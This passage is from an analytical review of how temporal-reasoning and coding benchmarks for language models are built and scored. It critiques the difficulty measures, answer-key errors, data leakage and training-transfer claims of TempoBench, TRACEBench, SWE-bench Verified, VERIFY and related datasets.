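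For the 2026 revision, Holzer and colleagues used gradient boosting to predict scores on MIN. They found that path length had a moderate effect, while trace length and effect depth had little. It is unclear how path length differs from trace length, since their descriptions of the test set use both terms for the number of steps. If two features are nearly identical, a regression can rely on either one, so a low SHAP value for trace length doesn't mean that the number of steps is unimportant.

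Models without extended reasoning did better when fewer steps had the answer "no constraints". Holzer and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle to discard irrelevant information. But a model that always copies the guard will get every such step wrong on any machine, so its score falls as these steps become more common. The small trained models showed the opposite pattern, as expected, since they often answer "no constraints" by default. The effect of this feature therefore depends on how well a model's default behavior matches the answer key, and is weak evidence of how hard the reasoning is.

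The reasoning configurations were more sensitive to the number of states. Holzer and colleagues suggest that these models were trying to simulate the whole machine. Machines with fewer states also led to more overspecification, which they attribute to these machines having more transitions per state and more literals in their guards. The sizes they report don't clearly support this explanation, since the seven-state arbiter has about two transitions per state and the largest chomp machine has about ten.

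### Seven machines are a small sample

SHAP values explain the regression's predictions, not the language model's behavior, and the regression can only learn from the machines in the data. The revision's 1,500 samples come from seven specifications. If each specification supplies one machine, the number of states takes at most seven values, so the effective sample size for questions about machine size is seven.

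A regression can also confuse the effect of size with other properties of individual machines. The machine with 69 states is a chomp game, and if that game is easy or hard for models for some other reason, such as the way its outputs change, the regression will attribute the effect to the number of states. More traces from the same machines would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this problem.

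A better test would change only the size of a machine. The RERS organizers already enlarge machines without changing their behaviour. A benchmark builder could do the same, then ask the same questions about both versions. Another test would fit the regression on six machines and predict the scores on the seventh. A high R² on new traces from the machines used to fit the regression is not evidence that it would predict scores well on a new machine.

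### More operators or more events

LTLBench comes closer to changing one setting at a time, because its generator takes the number of events and the number of operators as separate parameters. In 2024, Tang and Belle first fixed the number of events at two and raised the number of operators from one to nine, with 300 problems at each setting. Accuracy dropped most between one operator and two. Larger models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 72B, did clearly better with one operator, but all six models approached chance accuracy as operators were added.

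Many of the one-operator problems aren't about time, which helps explain the first drop, along with the added complexity. Four of the generator's seven operators ("not", "and", "or" and "if … then") have no temporal meaning. If the generator chooses each operator equally often, 57% of one-operator formulas contain no temporal operator, and a model can solve these knowing only the start event. The share falls to 33% with two operators and 22% with three.

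The one-operator test must also contain many repeats among its 300 problems. Two events allow only four graphs, each with two possible start events, and there are 20 different formulas with one operator, which makes 160 possible problems. At the other settings, the margin of error for 300 problems is about six percentage points, too wide to distinguish neighbouring settings once accuracy is close to 50%.

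Tang and Belle then fixed the number of operators at two and raised the number of events from two to nine. Accuracy tended to fall, but less clearly. This may be because a formula with two operators can mention at most three events. A larger graph has more arrows to read, but many of them don't affect the answer.

The formulas in the interval logic test of Bellodi and colleagues have up to 139 symbols and 11 levels of nested operators. When models were tested in 2025, accuracy generally fell as formulas became longer and more deeply nested, but not steadily. With several prompts, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B did worst on formulas that were not the longest or most deeply nested.

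The generator's substitution rule may explain part of this. The formula ⟨A⟩⟨A⟩p → ⟨L⟩p is valid, where ⟨L⟩ moves to an interval that starts after the current one has ended. If a formula with 50 symbols replaces p on both sides, the result is much longer and may be more deeply nested, but it is valid for the same reason. A model that recognizes the pattern can ignore the inserted part. The generator can obscure the pattern by moving negations inward, and neither length nor nesting fully measures how much harder this makes the formula.

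### A difficulty score for time intervals

TRACEBench calculates a difficulty score before any model is given the question. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, generate sets of events and use the thirteen relations of Allen's interval algebra to state how some pairs are related. The model has to infer an unstated relation. For instance, if A is before B and B overlaps C, then A is before C.

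The score for n events is

D = n^1.75 × w̄,

where w̄ is the average weight of the stated relations. The weights reflect how hard Zhou and colleagues expect each relation to be:

| Relation, including its inverse | Weight |
|---|---|
| equals | 0.8 |
| before | 1.0 |
| meets | 1.1 |
| starts, finishes | 1.5 |
| overlaps, during | 2.0 |

They chose the exponent 1.75 so that the smallest problem, with three events and two stated relations, scores 10 at the average weight of 1.46. The example above has an average weight of 1.5 and scores 10.3.

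The benchmark has 1,200 questions at six difficulty levels, from 10 to 185. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported a correlation of about −0.96 between difficulty and accuracy for eight reasoning models. They presumably calculated it from the average accuracy at each level, because individual right or wrong answers would rarely correlate so strongly with difficulty.

This is strong evidence that the levels get harder, but not that the formula weighs its parts correctly. At the average weight, a score of 185 requires about 16 events. Going from three events to 16 multiplies the first factor by almost 19, while the average weight can vary 2.5-fold at most, and much less when a problem mixes many relations. The number of events alone would probably predict accuracy almost as well. To test the weights, one would need to compare problems with the same number of events but different relations.

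The score also does not measure how many steps of inference a question requires. Two of 16 events may be linked through a single third event or only through a long chain, and the score is the same in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues also check each step of a model's written reasoning with a constraint solver. Mid-sized models reached the right answer through invalid steps about 28% of the time. Smaller models sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. On the hardest problems, small and mid-sized models tended to repeat themselves endlessly, while the most advanced models produced valid reasoning that grew too long for their context window. Accuracy at the top levels therefore depends partly on how much a model can write, and a larger context window could raise it without improving the model's reasoning.

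### Which settings have predicted errors

The structure of the formula has been the most consistent predictor of difficulty. The evidence comes from translation as well as from the results for LTLBench and interval logic. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (June 2026), models were less successful at translating English into LTL when the formula was longer or more deeply nested, or when the smallest Büchi automaton found for it was larger. The paper measured length on the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark so that padding would not count. The length of the English text was a less consistent predictor.

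More steps also lead to more errors when the range of step counts is wide enough, as in the tests of long procedures and Turing machines. TempoBench covers only 3 to 15 steps, and its SHAP analysis is inconclusive about trace length. The number of events had a strong effect in TRACEBench and a weaker one in LTLBench, where most events in a large graph may be irrelevant to the formula.

The evidence on distance in time is mixed. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in controlled experiments that accuracy fell markedly as they increased the distance between events, the number of constraints or the number of propositions. In TempoBench, effect depth made little difference. The two results don't contradict each other, because effect depth is not the distance from effect to cause, and TempoBench limits both to 14 steps.

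Machine size has not been a reliable predictor of difficulty. The hard items in the first TempoBench were easier to trace, and in the revision the number of states mattered mainly for the reasoning configurations on cause questions. To make simulation questions harder, a builder therefore has more reason to lengthen the traces and choose machines whose state depends on inputs from many steps ago than to add states.

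## Formal generation against human-curated and model-generated data

Instead of synthesizing machines, a benchmark builder can collect problems from people's work or have a language model write them. The table compares these sources on six points.

| | Human-curated | Model-generated | Formally generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of labels | depends on the reviewers | the text may not match the facts behind the labels | follows from the machine and the exact question |
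| Leakage into training data | likely if the problems and solutions are public | possible if the facts are public | new traces on demand, but often from public specifications |
| Cost per item | several expert reviews | a few model calls, plus checks | seconds of computing |
| Control of difficulty | by selecting among existing problems | partial, such as the number of events | direct, within the limits of the synthesis tool |
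| Variety | whatever the source material contains | wide in wording | many traces, but often few machines |
| Likeness to real tasks | high | mostly in the wording | low, because the model sees the whole system |

### Errors in a human-checked answer key

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented example of human curation, although it tests programming rather than reasoning about time. Each of its 500 problems comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model is given a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Tests that the model can't see then determine whether the change is correct.

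This key took a lot of expert work. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems to select the 500, with three developers reviewing each problem. That is about ten reviews for every problem they kept.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.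 In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out.

These percentages correspond to 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if all 362 unaudited problems are sound. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now marks the benchmark as flawed.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on September 1, 2026. That is 15 failures on 500 problems. If Vals AI used the same problems and tests, the model passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered the original fixes from its training data, and the score doesn't show which.

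When a program computes the answer key from the machine in the prompt, nobody has to guess which solutions the tests should accept. But formal generation has its own errors. The code printed for LTLBench drops transitions, the interval logic test starts from two invalid formulas, and TempoBench's key may answer a different question from the one in its prompt. Such errors can affect a large part of a benchmark, but they are easier to repair because a corrected program can relabel every item. By comparison, OpenAI's audit took at least 828 expert reviews to examine 138 problems.

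### Stories written by a language model

*Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning* (2024) describes TGQA, a set of temporal questions that uses a language model to write the text and rules to produce the answers. The paper splits YAGO11k, a large graph of facts with dates, into small graphs with a limited number of events, replaces the names, and has GPT-3.5 turn each small graph into a story. Rules then generate questions and answers from the graph, for example about the order of events or how long they lasted.

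The answers are correct for the graph, but the model under test usually has to work from the story, and GPT-3.5 tended to leave some events' end dates out of the stories. If the graph has someone working for a company from 1980 to 1990 but the story gives only the 1980 start, the answer key will list the job's length as ten years, which a reader can't work out from the story. Questions about which event began first would still be answerable, so these errors should be concentrated in questions about duration and overlap. Reporting one error rate for the whole set could hide this pattern.

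To find mismatches, the builders asked GPT-3.5 when each event in the story happened and compared its answers with the graph. People then only have to check that the story and graph agree. However, the same model wrote the story and answers the questions about it, and it might give a plausible time that the story doesn't state.

The new names are meant to stop models from answering from memory. Holzer and colleagues give the example of a graph about who has been to the moon, where a model could answer questions without reading the graph. But *Test of Time* (2024) notes that replacing names can introduce factual inconsistencies. For example, a replacement name may belong to a real person whose life doesn't fit the story.

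The Test of Time benchmark avoids both problems by inventing the facts. A program generates a random graph and labels each connection with a relation and the time interval during which it holds. The main set has 2,800 questions, with ten samples for each combination of seven graph generators, eight question types, and five ways of ordering the facts. This design lets researchers test whether a model does worse just because the facts come in a different order, which would be hard to do with collected stories.

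Test of Time shows that a benchmark can have computed answers without temporal logic or synthesis. To find who held a position in a given year, a program only has to look up the intervals in a graph. The graph has no rule for how one event leads to another, so Holzer and colleagues object that nobody can infer causes from it, whereas a program can infer them from a Mealy machine.

### Puzzles without a solution

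A program that generates problems can also generate impossible ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Critics pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The models had still received zero for failing to solve these versions.

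A solvability test would have caught the unsolvable puzzles. With six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, and a program can search them all in a moment. The unsolvable puzzles don't explain all the failures, because models also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Reactive synthesis includes such a test, because an unrealizable specification yields no machine to ask questions about. The test doesn't cover later steps, such as wording the question.

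### What a large number of items conceals

Holzer and colleagues generated 24,000 traces for the first version of TempoBench on an ordinary laptop processor. For the revision, they produced 279 million tokens of training data within hours on consumer hardware, a rate of growth that no human-curated benchmark could match.

The number of items in a benchmark is a poor measure of its variety. TempoBench's items come from seven machines in three families, so one new kind of controller would add more variety than a thousand more traces. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified vary far more, although they are all in Python and come from a limited number of projects. Test of Time has seven ways of generating graphs and eight types of question.

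Curators can't easily make a benchmark of real problems harder, because they have to find harder problems. The reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified change an average of only about 17 lines in a sample examined by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A formal generator can make its problems harder as soon as models improve, by lengthening a trace or moving a cause further back in it.

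### Leakage of answers and machines

SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to leakage because the projects it draws on publish both the bugs and their fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

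TempoBench can replace any leaked trace with a new one. Its specifications are more exposed because SYNTCOMP publishes them, but public specifications are a smaller problem than public answers. Training on an arbiter specification may help a model predict that two clients never get a grant at once. The specification doesn't show that state 6 leads to state 4, because the synthesis tool creates and numbers the states.

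The overlap between training and test data matters more for the models that Holzer and colleagues trained themselves. They used different traces for training and testing, but the same machines. Different traces can follow exactly the same path. The seven-state arbiter has four transitions out of its start state and two out of every other state, which gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ paths of n steps:

| Steps | Possible paths |
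|---|---|
| 3 | 16 |
| 6 | 128 |
| 15 | 65,536 |

In every state except the first, the arbiter ignores one of its two inputs, so changing that input gives a different trace with the same states and outputs. Half of the test samples have three to six steps, and the arbiter has only 240 paths of those lengths. If the 50,000 training samples are divided evenly, each machine has about 7,100. Unless Holzer and colleagues also separated the data by path, many of the short test paths probably appear in the training data.

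Hiding most of the transitions made the trained Llama model's simulation score collapse, so the model had not simply memorized the machines. It could still have learned shortcuts that work on these seven machines but fail on others. On the seven-state arbiter, for example, a model can learn that the current input never affects the current output. A direct test would be to train a model on arbiters and load balancers, then test it on chomp games or newly written specifications.

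### Training on traces and testing elsewhere

Holzer and colleagues also tested whether training on TempoBench helps with other tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on TempoBench, general instructions (SlimOrca), mathematics problems (OpenMathInstruct-1), code, and several mixtures of these. The TempoBench samples include step-by-step reasoning, which the program writes along with the answer. This reasoning seems to matter, because when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers alone, its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 51.0% to 28.9%.

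The tests of transfer to causal questions used two existing benchmarks. CLadder asks yes-or-no questions about short stories that come with a causal graph and probabilities. CauGym has causal estimation problems, and the tests used only its yes-or-no types. Some questions are about mediation. If a drug lowers blood pressure and this helps patients recover, the natural indirect effect is the part of the benefit that comes through blood pressure, and the natural direct effect is the part that comes by other routes. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect on recovery with blood pressure held at a chosen value.

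The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Questions | Untrained | SlimOrca | SlimOrca and mathematics | SlimOrca and TempoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, natural indirect effect | 35.5% | 43.9% | 54.2% | 63.5% |
| CLadder, natural direct effect | 55.3% | 59.6% | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| CLadder, all types | 32.5% | 51.9% | 55.5% | 55.1% |
| CauGym, controlled direct effect | 15.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
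| CauGym, yes-or-no average | 11.0% | 51.2% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

Holzer and colleagues emphasize a 19.6-point gain on natural indirect effects, from 43.9% with 50,000 samples of SlimOrca alone to 63.5% with a 100,000-sample mixture of SlimOrca and TempoBench data. Adding mathematics problems to SlimOrca instead of TempoBench data raises the score to 54.2%, so the advantage of TempoBench over mathematics problems is 9.3 points.

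The published percentages for this question type are consistent with a test of 107 questions, so 9.3 points would be ten questions. With so few questions, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 13 points. The 19.6-point gain is outside this margin, but the 9.3-point gain in the fairer comparison is within it. Each condition was also trained only once, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with another random seed. Holzer and colleagues advise treating differences of a few points as noise.

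They argue that the three mediation types are the most informative because the model has to work out which variables to hold fixed, so scores on all three should improve. Compared with training on SlimOrca alone, adding TempoBench raised the score on natural indirect effects, lowered it by 4.2 points on natural direct effects, and left it unchanged on controlled direct effects. Across all CLadder questions, the model trained on the mixture scored 55.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced yes-or-no questions. The untrained model scored well below 50%, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the required form.

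The Qwen results give little support for transfer. The untrained model scored 64.1% on CLadder, and nine of the ten training conditions lowered this score. The exception was training on a small TempoBench set, which raised it to 64.3%. Holzer and colleagues had cut this set down to match the number of tokens in the mathematics data, leaving about 2,000 samples by their token counts. At their batch size of 384, one pass through the set would update the model only about five times, so a nearly unchanged score is to be expected. On natural direct effects, the model trained on this set scored 68.1%, which is 21.3 points above the model trained on mathematics but 12.7 points below the untrained one. On CauGym's yes-or-no average, only one of the ten trained Qwen models beat the untrained model, and it was trained on mathematics.

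The smaller Llama model scored 52.5% on CLadder after training on SlimOrca and TempoBench, and 54.9% after SlimOrca alone.

Some of the scores on general benchmarks also look unreliable. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the Llama-3.1-8B models score either 60–63% or 79–80%. Untrained Llama is in the lower group, and models trained on two of the mixtures with TempoBench are in the upper one. The gap is more likely due to two different scoring methods than to training. For the model trained on TempoBench alone, even the SIM score differs between comparisons (55.3%, 59.8% and 19.9%).

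Training on TempoBench did improve results on its own questions. Llama-3.2-3B went from 0% to 13.9% on MIN+ after training on TempoBench alone, while no other dataset raised it above 1%. The advantage was small for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 15.2% with a mixture of SlimOrca and TempoBench and 13.3% with a mixture of SlimOrca and code. The models can thus learn something about this task from the traces, but there is no good evidence yet that it carries over to other causal questions.

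### What only real failures supply

Engineers diagnosing a failure rarely have a complete list of the system's transitions. They have incomplete logs and many irrelevant signals, and the system may not behave as documented. Root-cause benchmarks are designed to reproduce these conditions. Holzer and colleagues cite 2025 scores of 11.3% on OpenRCA, which tests whether language models can locate the causes of software failures, and 11.4% on ITBench, which tests AI agents on real-world IT tasks. Both scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

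These scores are lower than those on MIN+, but they come from different models and scoring rules, so we can't use the difference to measure how much difficulty the missing information adds. Holzer and colleagues call TempoBench a lower bound on the difficulty of such tasks, because its machines are deterministic and the prompt shows them in full. This is plausible for systems with the same structure. But a real failure can be easier than a formal question, for instance when the log contains an error message that names the faulty part.

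The answer key is harder to establish for real cases. Nobody can rerun a past failure with one input changed, so the key may depend on what engineers concluded at the time. A benchmark builder can instead cause a fault on purpose in a test system and so know the cause, although other conditions may also have been necessary for the failure.

Even benchmark problems taken from real projects can leave out much of the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three account for 95 of its 500 problems. Maintainers want more from a change than passing tests, so a high score overstates how useful the model's code would be.

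A formal benchmark could resemble real failures more closely by hiding the machine and giving the language model logs of several runs. The program would still have access to the true machine, but different machines can produce the same logs for different reasons, as the two arbiters did. To keep the answer unique, the builder would have to check that the cause is the same in every machine consistent with the logs, or at least in every such machine up to a certain size.

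### Expert templates with matching traces

Some datasets use formal tools for the logic, and people or language models for the English. Their task is usually to translate English into LTL.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, which starts from 43 pairs of sentence patterns and formulas. Experts wrote 36 of these for an earlier project, and English and colleagues added seven. A program fills the patterns with actions and objects from a warehouse, traffic-light, or search-and-rescue setting. Each pattern comes with rules for building one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Finally, GPT-4o removes sentences it labels nonsensical or incorrect.

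A program can check whether each trace satisfies its formula, but it can't check whether the formula means the same as the English sentence. In one printed example, the sentence has the form "if A holds and B holds next, then C holds in the step after that". The formula begins with "globally", so the rule applies at every step, but the sentence doesn't include that condition. A model that applies the rule only at the first step gives a defensible answer that doesn't match the key.

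The two traces may not reveal this difference, because both formulas accept a trace that always obeys the rule and reject one that breaks it at the first step. English and colleagues nevertheless suggest that checking traces can replace comparison with the correct formula. The two methods mostly agreed in their experiments. For NL2TL, the best translation system, the scores were identical in two settings and differed by 0.7 points in the third.

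VLTL-Bench also separates errors in logic from errors in vocabulary. NL2TL translated every sentence correctly when placeholders such as "prop_1" stood for the actions. It got only 46% to 60% right when it also had to handle the actual phrases, for example by matching "long chair" to the object "bench". The perfect score is hard to interpret because there are only 43 patterns, and English and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the variety of the logic. The small number does let experts review every pattern, and correcting one corrects every sentence made from it.

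### Sentences written by a model from checked formulas

Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) aimed for more variety in *VERIFY*. Their dataset has more than 200,000 entries in 13 domains, such as financial services and home automation. A program generates formulas, and Spot simplifies them and filters out invalid ones. Rules translate each formula into a stiff intermediate English such as "Always(IF system_ready THEN (check_a Until check_b))". A parser translates this back into LTL, and Spot confirms that the result is equivalent to the original. DeepSeek-R1 then invents a meaning for each variable and writes an ordinary English sentence.

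The formal guarantee does not cover this last step, so Quansah and colleagues checked the sentences in 10,000 random entries by hand and found errors in fewer than 1%. They also used Llama 3.3 to judge another sample, 18% of the dataset, and it accepted more than 97%. In a set of 200,000, a 1% error rate would mean 2,000 wrong sentences, and a 3% rate would mean 6,000. Both rates are well below the 16% of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI found flawed, although judging one sentence is much simpler than judging the tests for a program.

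Model and human checks could miss the same mistakes. Quansah and colleagues acknowledge that one language model may overlook errors that another makes. People also have gaps in their understanding, including the researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested on LTL.

The word "until" is a likely source of such errors. Besides U, VERIFY uses a weak version, φ W ψ, which also allows φ to hold forever without ψ happening. Quansah and colleagues introduce their work with a rule that security lights must stay on until the door is closed, and they formalize it with U. If the door stays open forever and the lights stay on, this violates the formula, but most people would say the lights had followed the rule. The translation back into LTL can't detect this problem, because the parser reads "Until" as U by definition.

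This ambiguity can also affect the scores. The best model that Quansah and colleagues trained produced an equivalent formula for only 31.5% of the English sentences. They examined 100 wrong answers from another model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and found that 28 confused similar operators, most often U with W or G with F. A sentence that says only "until" may fit both U and W, but the model gets credit only for the one in the answer key. Some of the 28 errors may therefore be errors in the English sentences.
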